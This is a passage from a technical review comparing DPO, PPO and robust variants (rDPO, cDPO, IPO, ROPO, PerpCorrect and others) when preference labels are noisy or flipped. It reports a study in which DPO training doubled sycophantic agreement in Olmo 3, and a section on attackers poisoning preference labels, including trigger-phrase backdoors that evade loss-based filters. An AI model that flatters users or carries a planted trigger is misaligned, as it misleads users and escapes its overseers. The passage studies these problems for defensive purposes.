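The first-round results closely match the theory. Without added flips, DPO gains 8.2 points over 50%. If the gain shrank in proportion to $1-2\varepsilon$, it would be 6.6 points at a 10% flip rate and 3.3 points at 30%. The measured gains are 6.8 and 3.0 points.

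Single-round experiments can't show the harm that flipped labels cause in later rounds. Without added flips, every round improves the model. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the second round helps, but the third undoes part or all of its gain. The damage can be greater on unfamiliar prompts. At 10% flips, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts fell from 57.4% after the second round to 51.1% after the third. Fu and Xue attribute this to errors that accumulate as each policy becomes the reference for the next. Their run without added flips supports that explanation, since repetition alone did not cause a decline.

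This weakens one argument for DPO, that it avoids a reward model's errors on new answers. Repeated DPO with an AI judge also trains on new answers, including the judge's errors in comparing them.

Single-round DPO also performs worse at moderate flip rates. In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) flipped 20% of the training labels and reported that standard DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, fell by 8.7%. The win rate with the original labels was 62.8%, so the noisy result would be 54.1% if the fall is in percentage points, or 57.3% if it is relative to the original rate. Either fall is close to the average loss of 7.1 points that Wang and colleagues found for DPO at the same flip rate.

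### Adding flips to labels that are already noisy

Most of these experiments start with labels that are already noisy. Wang and colleagues point out that a 0% flip rate in their tables does not mean the labels are free of noise. *PLC-DPO* (2026) flips up to 30% of UltraFeedback's existing labels without correcting them first. To get a small set of trustworthy pairs from the same kind of data, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) used three language models to check the labels and reversed those that all three rejected.

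If a share $e$ of the original labels is wrong and an experimenter flips a share $\varepsilon$ at random, some flips create errors and others repair them. The total error rate is

$$e + \varepsilon - 2e\varepsilon$$

If 20% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the total error rate to 32%, and flipping 40% raises it to 44%. A chart labeled 0% to 40% noise would then actually cover 20% to 44%. It could not show how the method would perform on clean labels, or how much the original errors had already reduced performance.

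Errors in the test labels can also hide a decline. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 80%, and a true loss of 10 points in accuracy appears as a loss of 6. This may partly explain why results on the original Anthropic-HH look so stable. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), DPO's accuracy on that dataset falls only from 62.3% at 10% random flips to 57.0% at 40%. On Golden HH, where the chosen answers are better and easier to recognize, Kong and colleagues' DPO score falls by 39 points over the same range. The small drop on Anthropic-HH is therefore weak evidence that DPO is robust, because the model had little measured accuracy to lose.

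Using a reward model as the annotator gives the experimenter clean labels to start from, but they are clean only in the sense that they match the model's preferences. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the same gold model labeled the training pairs and judged the trained policy, so the win rate measures how well DPO recovers that model's preferences, including any quirks that people would not share.

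Random flips also differ from human mistakes. They are harsher in that they reverse obvious choices as often as close ones, while a careful annotator seldom prefers a nonsensical answer to a good one. But a model with enough data can average them out, which makes them milder than systematic errors such as a preference for long answers.

Random flips also don't simulate real disagreement between people. People who prefer short answers will choose them across different questions, so their labels form a consistent minority view. Flipping a random fifth of the majority's labels produces the same overall rate of disagreement, but the flipped labels don't reflect anyone's preferences.

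## How do the methods fare with errors that people and AI judges really make?

RLHF has produced good models from real, imperfect labels. PPO has usually done slightly better than DPO in comparisons on real preference data. When the labels come from a judge too weak for the task, DPO adds little to supervised fine-tuning, but the main study of that problem did not test PPO.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT's success suggests that RLHF can work with inconsistent labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the model on choices by about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons, so there was usually no second label that could reveal a mistake.

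The training worked. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Part of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training, but labelers also preferred the PPO models to models that had only been through that stage.

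Labelers who supplied no training labels preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who did, so the model had not simply learned the habits of its own labelers. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. They were nearly as good at predicting a labeler's choice as another labeler would have been.

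InstructGPT shows that RLHF can work with inconsistent labels, but not how robust it is to them, because OpenAI did not train a second model on cleaner labels for comparison. The labelers who judged the finished model may also share errors with those who trained it. The model probably did learn to hedge from its labels. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned this from labelers, whom they had told to reward humility about what one knows.

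### PPO and DPO on the same real data

Two studies from 2024 trained PPO and DPO on the same preference datasets. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama2-7B with each method on Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and called the rest ties. Both methods coped with the dataset's errors well enough to beat the answers it labeled as preferred. PPO won 57% of those comparisons and lost 22%, while DPO won 55% and lost 24%.

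The gap was much wider on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The table shows how often the trained models gave safe answers, and how helpful the answers were relative to those of Beaver, a model released with the dataset:

| Training | Safe answers | Relative helpfulness |
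|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Xu and colleagues blame DPO's poor first result on a mismatch between the starting model's answers and those in the dataset, and on noisy or controversial pairs. The extra fine-tuning supports the first explanation, since it raised safety by 16 points without any change to the preference labels. The evidence for the second is weaker, because removing pairs in which both answers are unsafe could help even if every label were right. The label on such a pair can correctly mark the less dangerous answer, but DPO will still make that unsafe answer more likely relative to the other.

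A bad result from either method on noisy data may have little to do with the noise, as programming results from the same study show. The researchers obtained nearly perfect labels by running the code against tests. The model trained with DPO still scored zero on a set of competition problems and often wrote meaningless code, while the model trained with PPO scored 22.4%. On introductory problems from another benchmark, PPO with a small batch size cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes to training raised it to 44.4%.

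*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on five datasets. Each run started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and used at most 60,908 pairs. The overall score was an average over 11 tests, grouped into six categories. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
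| Chatbot Arena (votes by website visitors) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic-HH (paid annotators) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI judge) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI judge) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO in every comparison, but by only 0.7 points on average. It did better on coding, safety and reasoning but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness.

PPO's safety advantage over DPO came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where Ivison and colleagues suspect that visitors tended to prefer toxic answers. The starting model scored 91.8 for safety. Training on the visitors' votes reduced this to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. Instruction following improved by similar amounts, 6.6 points with DPO and 5.5 with PPO, so PPO's smaller drop in safety was not merely a result of learning less. This hints that PPO resisted an unwanted pattern in real labels better than DPO did. But the evidence comes from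 a single dataset, and the visitors may have wanted the answers they voted for, in which case their votes were not errors.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, while PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.7 points. UltraFeedback contains AI ratings of several aspects of each answer, as well as an overall score. Choosing the better answer by the average of the separate ratings, instead of the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, also 0.7 points.

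Ivison and colleagues also found that a better reward model may barely improve the policy. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one improved best-of-16 sampling by 4.2 points, but improved the PPO policy by only 0.6 (the first figure covers fewer tests). The experiments with random flips that tested only the reward model may therefore overstate how much a better reward model would help PPO.

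Neither study varied the quality of the labels while holding the rest of the data fixed, so although they show that well-tuned PPO is usually somewhat stronger on real data, they don't show that it is more robust.

### How training pipelines use the two methods

DPO spread because it made preference training accessible, so its popularity doesn't show that it copes well with the messy data of real projects. When it appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, according to the RLHF Book lecture, and most open models had only had supervised fine-tuning. Researchers still needed until the fall to find data and settings that worked with DPO. Lambert puts DPO and its relatives "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. He thinks leading models still use them because they are simple and because data often matters much more than the algorithm.

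Some recent pipelines use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes open models from the Allen Institute for AI trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Reinforcement learning gave better results when it started from the DPO model than from the fine-tuned one. For the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral instead applies an online form of DPO after reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring new answers from the policy. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of DPO so that the reward acts on the policy's own answers, not on a fixed dataset.

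Human labels often play a smaller part in these pipelines than they did in InstructGPT. *Rufus-Air* uses prompts from Anthropic-HH for reinforcement learning but not the human choices, and all its rewards come from an existing open reward model. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that many new projects avoid collecting human preferences because of the cost and difficulty. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest commercial models is unknown.

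When people don't label the pairs, errors can come from the rule used to construct them. For 125,000 of Olmo 3's DPO pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller. Such a label is wrong only if the small model writes the better answer. But even correct labels can teach a bad habit if the larger model's answers share one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreement that flatters the user) more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO. Later reinforcement learning did not remove this behavior. DPO produced less of it with pairs judged by a GPT model than with pairs made from a large and a small model.

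### Small models and hurried people as annotators

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested DPO with annotators who were not good enough for the task. In most of the experiments, a small language model (2 or 7 billion parameters) served as the annotator, and a larger one (7 or 70 billion) learned from it.

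The three tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; BIRD, which requires writing SQL queries to answer questions about a database; and SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe requests that the model should refuse. The researchers could check the mathematics and SQL automatically, and used GPT-4o to judge SaferPaca.

The small model wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, some of which contained mistakes. The researchers trained a second version of it to prefer correct demonstrations to answers from half-trained models. This version then supplied the preference data by choosing between pairs of answers from the larger model. Its errors were systematic, and some came from failures of reasoning.

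Supervised fine-tuning worked fairly well. The larger model always outperformed the small one it had imitated, though it did worse than a model trained on correct demonstrations. DPO then helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the model worse. On GSM8K with the 2-billion-parameter annotator, accuracy was 35.9% after the first round of DPO and 34.1% after the fourth. The researchers had kept only the 15% of comparisons about which the judge was most confident. When they used every comparison, accuracy after one round was 32%.

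To find out which kind of bad data was responsible, Ye and colleagues replaced the judge with an oracle that compared answers with the truth. DPO then improved the model even when the demonstrations had been faulty, although good demonstrations helped further. The unreliable comparisons had therefore stopped DPO from helping.

Changing beta did not solve the problem. Lower values worked better with the oracle because they let the policy move further from its starting point, but with the unreliable judge, low values led to overoptimization and left the policy worse than before DPO. With this judge, only a narrow range of higher values improved the policy, and only slightly.

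This fits the earlier calculations, in which systematic errors, unlike random flips, gave some worse answers the higher score. A low beta lets training move the policy toward those answers, so a bad judge is a reason to use a high beta. But a model that has learned mistakes from bad demonstrations needs a low beta to unlearn them, and Ye and colleagues' models were trained with both bad demonstrations and a bad judge.

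Ye and colleagues also tried IPO, cDPO and rDPO, three variants of DPO that others had proposed for noisy or overconfident preferences. After four rounds, the variants' accuracy on the same GSM8K task was between 33.9% and 35.3%, close to standard DPO's. They suggest that methods designed for random flips are poorly suited to systematic errors, especially when the demonstrations are faulty too.

Their own remedy, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

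1. Divide the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot repeat memorized mistakes.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new answer wins. In the experiments with small models, at most 15% of the demonstrations could change in one round.
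4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the repaired set, and repeat.

On the same task, accuracy reached 38.5% in the third round and was 37.9% in the fourth. The method also beat DPO in the other three combinations of task and model sizes. Performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations without consulting the annotator, so the poor comparisons did contain useful information that DPO had failed to use. One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong comparison in label refinement puts only one bad demonstration into the dataset. Another is that the next model starts afresh, whereas each round of DPO continues from a policy that may have absorbed earlier errors.

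A further experiment used online workers instead of the small models. They had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations for everyday instructions, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. This time DPO improved the 70-billion-parameter model. The model improved quickly and then leveled off with a low beta, and improved slowly with a high one. Label refinement improved it more over the two rounds.

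The results most resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests that people in a hurry could still tell which of two everyday answers was better. Attention checks had removed careless workers, so the labels were probably better than an unscreened group would have given, and the result may not extend to such a group. The researchers collected comparisons only for the DPO model with a beta of 0.1 and reused them for other values, which may have put the runs with those values at a disadvantage in the second round.

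The study is strong evidence that DPO is not robust to a judge's systematic errors. It cannot show whether RLHF would do better, because Ye and colleagues did not train any model with PPO, as they acknowledge. When they conclude that RLHF may no longer be the best use of human comparisons, they mean RLHF in the wider sense that includes DPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied deliberately corrupted labels in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* and found that corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to affect DPO, compared with at least 4% reported for PPO.

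### Added noise in a public health task

In one experiment, DPO scored higher on the main measure after researchers made its labels worse. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, used data from a mobile health program for mothers run by the nonprofit ARMMAN. Health workers in the simulated program could call only 210 of 2,100 mothers each week. A small language model had to turn an instruction such as "prioritize older individuals" into a formula for deciding whom to call. GPT-4o-mini labeled 9,500 pairs of formulas, covering 190 instructions, by comparing the simulated results of the two formulas in each pair.

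Kim and colleagues then flipped each label with 30% probability, which they describe as low noise. They scored the call plans with human-designed formulas for the same goals. DPO's average score rose from 5,465 to 5,707, or about 4%. Scores also rose for five variants of DPO that are more cautious. But when GPT-4o-mini compared the plans with reference plans, standard DPO's win rate fell from 15.4% to 13.8%.

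The researchers say the cause is hard to pin down, but offer two likely factors. The original labels were already noisy, because the instructions were ambiguous and the judge had to evaluate complicated consequences. DPO also tends to overfit small, fixed datasets, and the extra noise may have stopped it from learning accidental patterns in the labels. This is plausible, because when every label favors the same response, DPO can widen that response's lead over the alternative without limit, and random flips cap that lead. If overconfidence was the problem, a higher beta or shorter training might have helped without corrupting any labels.

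The DPO model trained on noisy labels still did not reliably follow the instructions. When asked to prioritize midday calls, it gave more weight to the slot from 10:30 to 12:30 than to the one from 12:30 to 3:00. The apparent benefit of noise also did not carry over to UltraFeedback, a larger and more general dataset, where the same flip rate cut DPO's win rate from 43.8% to 36.2% and its average reward model score by about a sixth.

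## Which changes to training make it tolerate wrong labels?

Several changes to training reduce the harm from randomly flipped labels, and most of them work for both reward models and DPO. None has been reliable across datasets. Some alter the loss in the same way for every pair, while others estimate which labels are wrong, either before or during training.

### Softening every label

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed in 2023, treats every label as probably right instead of certainly right. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward and $\varepsilon$ the assumed flip rate. The ordinary DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. cDPO mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite label:

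$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, cDPO's loss on a single label is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.8, which corresponds to a lead $\Delta$ of 1.39. Plain DPO would keep increasing that lead without limit. cDPO therefore limits overconfidence, as random flips may have done in the public health experiment, but without corrupting any labels.

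cDPO does not undo flips that are already in the data. In the flatmates example, 90% of careful annotators prefer summary A, and a flip rate of 0.2 reduces A's share of the recorded votes to 74%. cDPO's target is then 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or 64%. The flips reduce A's lead from 2.20 to 1.05 under DPO, and cDPO's correction reduces it further, to 0.59. *ROPO* notes that cDPO is fully noise-tolerant only when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, where the target for every pair is 50% and the model learns nothing.

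### Canceling the flips on average

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the opposite label's loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO (rDPO) minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded label's loss has a weight of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the opposite label's loss has a weight of −0.2/0.6, or −0.33. Let $L$ be the loss on the correct label and $L'$ the loss on the reversed one. The correct label survives 80% of the time, so the average loss is

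$$0.8\left(\tfrac43 L - \tfrac13 L'\right) + 0.2\left(\tfrac43 L' - \tfrac13 L\right) = L$$

On average, the flips cancel and the clean loss remains. If A is the correct choice and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the clean loss is 0.105. Under rDPO, a record for A contributes −0.627 and a flipped record for B contributes 3.035. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average 0.105. In the flatmates example, rDPO turns the recorded 74% back into 90%.

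This correction makes the estimate more variable. At a flip rate of 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2, so chance differences in which labels flipped have a larger effect. This variability appears in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on rDPO's error as a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.67 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 5 at 0.4. The bound shrinks to zero with more data when the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features, but part of it remains for neural networks in general.

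The cancellation also depends on averaging over many labels. rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to DPO's weight of $\sigma(-\Delta)$, so at a flip rate of 0.2 a label's weight never falls below 0.33, however well the model has learned that label. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped label therefore does more harm in rDPO than in DPO, but argue that the correct labels also get more weight and outnumber the flipped ones. That argument works when the model learns rules that many pairs share. If the model memorizes pairs one by one, no other label offsets a wrong one, and rDPO's added weight makes the model memorize it more strongly.

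The flip rate also has to be right. If the recorded share is $\tilde P$ and the assumed flip rate is $\hat\varepsilon$, rDPO aims for

$$\hat P = \frac{\tilde P - \hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}$$

With 74% of the recorded votes for A and a true flip rate of 0.2, the results are:

| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference for A |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 74% |
| 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 90% |
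| 0.25 | 98% |
| 0.26 or more | The lead grows without limit |

Underestimating the rate of wrong labels leaves some of their damage uncorrected, while overestimating it by only six percentage points turns a 90% preference into a 100% preference. Beta then no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

### Giving the lead a fixed target

IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed to stop DPO from widening leads forever, makes no explicit allowance for wrong labels. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

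$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

Under IPO, each label pulls the lead towards one half and no further. When annotators disagree, the best lead is the share of votes minus one half. For summary A, that is 0.4 with clean labels and 0.24 after the flips. Random flips shrink every lead by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, whereas under DPO they shrink large leads more than small ones. Given unlimited data, multiplying beta by 0.6 would therefore restore the clean policy exactly, so IPO with an adjusted beta also corrects for random flips, though it too requires knowing the flip rate.

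With limited data, the bounded target helps less than this suggests. Kong and colleagues trained Llama2-7B with IPO on Golden HH, and its win rate against the dataset's chosen answers fell from 98.1% with 10% of labels flipped to 61.6% with 40% flipped. IPO scored higher than DPO at each of the four flip rates they tested, but its win rate fell almost as much, by 36 points compared with 39 for DPO.

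### Putting the flips into the prediction

A fourth correction leaves the labels alone and changes what the model predicts. If the model believes that 90% of people prefer A and knows that a fifth of the labels are flipped, it should expect 74% of the records to favor A. The loss compares that expectation with the record:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

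This loss is lowest when the expected share matches the recorded share. For a recorded share of 74%, that happens when the model's own preference is 90%. Chowdhury and colleagues rejected the loss because its average over flips does not equal the clean loss, but the minimum is correct without that equality. Wang and colleagues independently derived an equivalent form, which they call the unbiased reward model (URM) loss for reward models and UDPO for policies.

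The losses differ in how hard each label pushes. Suppose the model already gives A its true 90%, and the assumed flip rate is 0.2:

| Loss | Push from a label for A | Push from a label for B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| rDPO | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| UDPO | 0.07 | 0.21 |

With 74 labels for A and 26 for B, the pushes balance under rDPO and UDPO, so the model's preference for A stays at 90%. Under DPO and cDPO, the combined push from the B labels is stronger, so that preference shrinks. UDPO reaches the same balance as rDPO with much smaller pushes, and its push approaches zero when the model strongly disagrees with a label, so a few wrong labels cannot dominate a training step.

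Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm under their loss, and they advise setting it high enough to cover the likely noise. The proof assumes that, without labeling errors, everybody would prefer the same answer in each pair, so the model should learn to prefer that answer with certainty. But if only 90% of people truly prefer it, an assumed flip rate of 0.3 still drives the model to certainty, as it does under rDPO. The advice therefore suits questions with a right answer but is risky for questions of taste.

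### The same corrections in a reward model

All these losses depend only on the lead $\Delta$. A reward model also gives a lead, the difference between its two scores, so each correction applies to it unchanged. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trains reward models with the softened loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues apply their own correction in the same way. They call the two versions of the full RLHF procedure cPPO and rPPO.

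Chowdhury and colleagues tested both families on a simple task, continuing film reviews with a positive sentiment. An automatic classifier supplied the labels and the final score, which runs from 0 to 1. They removed near-ties, flipped 40% of the remaining labels at random and trained GPT-2-large:

| Method | Uncorrected | Softened labels | Unbiased correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
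| PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With clean labels, both DPO and PPO scored 0.99. This is one of the few experiments with flipped labels that compare a finished DPO policy with a finished PPO policy, and uncorrected DPO's score dropped less than PPO's. The margin is not firm evidence, because DPO's score varied widely during the same run, from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400. A sentiment task scored by one small classifier also differs greatly from training an assistant.

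The corrections help reward models less on harder data. At a 40% flip rate, Kong and colleagues' reward model ranked 86.3% of test pairs correctly without correction, 88.0% with softened labels and 90.6% with the unbiased loss. At a 10% flip rate, both corrections slightly lowered its accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured best-of-20 win rates for reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B. Averaged over two datasets and three flip rates, the win rate was 75.5% without correction, 75.7% with either of the older corrections and 79.4% with URM.

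### Judging each pair separately

Methods that use a single flip rate treat an obvious mistake and an obviously correct label as equally likely to be wrong. Other methods use the model's own predictions to tell them apart.

ROPO starts by changing the loss. To DPO's loss it adds a bounded term, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which can never exceed 1 however wrong the label looks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \alpha\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

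With $\alpha$ set to 14, as in the main experiments, the bounded term dominates. On its own, that term is lowest when the model is certain of whatever most labels favor, so random flips below 50% cannot change its optimum. However, this makes the model overestimate how strong preferences are. In the flatmates example, where the true preference for A is 90%, the combined loss settles at 99% with clean labels and 97% with noisy ones. *ROPO* keeps some of the ordinary loss partly because a model that is certain of every majority view could discriminate against minorities.

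After each round of training, ROPO filters out the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. It also generates new answers to the prompts from those pairs, marks them as worse than the original answers, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss for each prompt. The bounded term makes this filter more accurate. In a test on summaries, flipped pairs made up 60% of the discarded pairs, compared with about 34% when the researchers sorted by DPO's loss.

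The paper calls filtering the most effective part of the method, but in its Mistral-7B results with 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, changing the loss helped more. That change raised the win rate from DPO's 82.7% to 86.3%. Filtering then raised it to 88.1%, and the new answers lowered it to 87.7%. With no added flips, the changed loss alone did slightly worse than DPO.

*RE-PO* (2026) keeps suspect pairs and estimates the probability that each label is correct. It uses expectation–maximization, a procedure that alternates between guessing hidden facts from the current model and refitting the model to those guesses. Suppose one label in five is flipped and the model gives a recorded label a probability of 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

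$$\frac{0.8\times 0.1}{0.8\times 0.1 + 0.2\times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

If training gives the recorded direction a weight of 0.31 and the reverse direction 0.69, the net push towards the recorded label is 0.21, the same as under UDPO. The two approaches are closely related, but expectation–maximization can also estimate how reliable the annotators are during training. *RE-PO* proves that this method recovers their true reliability if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and each update uses all the data. Neither condition holds in ordinary training. In experiments with Mistral and Llama 3 models, adding the method to DPO and three similar algorithms raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0%.

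FA-DPO, the method in Xu and colleagues' *When Human Preferences Flip*, lets the flip rate differ from pair to pair. A small logistic regression predicts the rate from the answers' lengths, the probabilities the model assigns them, and their implicit rewards. The loss still accounts for flips in the prediction, but it uses each pair's own flip rate instead of a global one. A pair with a predicted rate of 0.5 has no influence on training, and a rate above 0.5 reverses the training direction for that pair. Training alternates between the language model and the regression, after a warm-up that gives the regression a starting point. On Golden HH with 20% flips, the warm-up raised accuracy from 85% to nearly 99% in one configuration.

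The regression can't identify the best-known systematic error, a bias toward longer answers, because it doesn't use which answer is longer. It uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference between them. It can therefore learn that annotators often mislabel pairs of very unequal length, but not that a label favoring the longer answer is less reliable than one favoring the shorter.

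PLC-DPO adds a third possibility, that neither answer is really better. It measures how far a pair's lead is above or below the recent average and converts this into three weights. A lead well above average counts as evidence that the label is right, one well below as evidence of a flip, and one near the average as evidence of a tie. Training uses these weights to combine the ordinary loss, the reversed loss and a loss that pulls the lead towards zero. The method runs plain DPO for the first 7% of training, then corrects only pairs where one weight clearly dominates. Without these precautions, its average win rate against DPO on four tests fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, so correcting labels too early was slightly worse than not correcting them.

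*PLC-DPO* reports a test with 20% of labels flipped, in which a flipped pair received a higher flip weight than an unflipped pair 73% of the time. That is useful but far from reliable. All these methods also share a weakness, because the model judges the same labels it learns from. If most labels favor confident falsehoods, the model will learn to favor them too, and the rare correct labels will look flipped.

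### Flips chosen by an attacker

The same weakness matters more when someone chooses which labels to flip. *RE-PO* is meant to handle adversarial feedback, among other errors, and estimating reliability could expose an annotator who mislabels everything. But an attacker who alters a few labels from each of many annotators would be harder to find.

A global correction such as rDPO offers almost no defense against an attacker who alters labels. As the previous section reported, corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to affect DPO. At that flip rate, rDPO's weights are 1.005 and −0.005, which makes it nearly identical to DPO. If the altered pairs all share a trigger phrase, the model can also learn the attacker's rule quickly. The altered labels then have small losses, so filters based on large losses don't catch them.

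### Repairing the data before training

Kong and colleagues' PerpCorrect judges whether labels are correct in a step separate from the final training. It uses perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. For each pair, it subtracts the log-perplexity of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. If a model that has learned good preferences gives summary A a log-perplexity of 1.2 and summary B 1.5, the difference is −0.3 when the label correctly prefers A and +0.3 when the label is flipped. A large positive difference therefore suggests a wrong label.

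1. Train a separate copy of the model with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels are known to be right. Before this step, the differences for correct and flipped labels overlap completely.
2. Compute the difference for every pair in the noisy dataset, and fit two bell curves to the results, one centered below zero for correct labels and one equally far above zero for flipped labels. The relative size of the second curve is an estimate of the flip rate.
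3. Take the pairs with the most negative differences as correct. Take those with the most positive differences as flipped, and reverse their labels. Train the separate model on these pairs together with the clean ones.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with a growing share of the data, which pulls the two curves apart.
5. Reverse every label whose difference lies above the point where the curves cross. Of all the rounds, keep the repaired dataset from the one in which the curves overlapped least.
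6. Train the final model on the repaired data with any method.

On Golden HH with 40% of labels flipped, repairing the data raised Llama2-7B's DPO score from 53.2% to 94.9%. The score rose with the number of clean pairs. In a separate test at the same flip rate, it was 81.4% with 10 clean pairs, 94.2% with 30 and 96.0% with 200. The repaired data also raised the reward model's score from 86.3% to 93.2%.

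Fifty reliable labels cost much less than 12,000, although PerpCorrect has to train the separate model and score the whole dataset several times. Ensuring that the 50 labels are reliable is harder. If the people who check them share the annotators' bias toward long answers, PerpCorrect will spread that bias by reversing correct labels elsewhere in the dataset.

Reward models trained on other data can replace the clean pairs. Yeh and colleagues ran a committee of eight reward models over Anthropic-HH, and its results are a natural basis for cleaning the dataset, but most of the labels they contradicted were probably not mistakes. Reversing all of those labels would correct some errors, but it would also flip many that reflect near-ties or differences in taste. Removing the doubtful pairs avoids teaching the opposite preference but loses some prompts.

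### Where the tests disagree

rDPO's results show how much these findings depend on the data. Each row below compares rDPO with plain DPO and the method proposed in that row's paper. The measures differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews | 40% | 0.88 | 0.99 | (rDPO) |
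| Kong and colleagues, Golden HH, Llama2-7B | 40% | 53.2 | 90.5 | 94.9 |
| Kong and colleagues, OpenAssistant, phi-2 | 40% | 52.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, Anthropic-HH, Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 69.8 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| *ROPO*, summaries, Mistral-7B | 40% | 49.6 | 52.6 | 75.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 40%, patterned | 65.0 | 64.0 | 78.9 |
| *PLC-DPO*, Nectar, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 50 (parity) | 44.4 | 56.5 |

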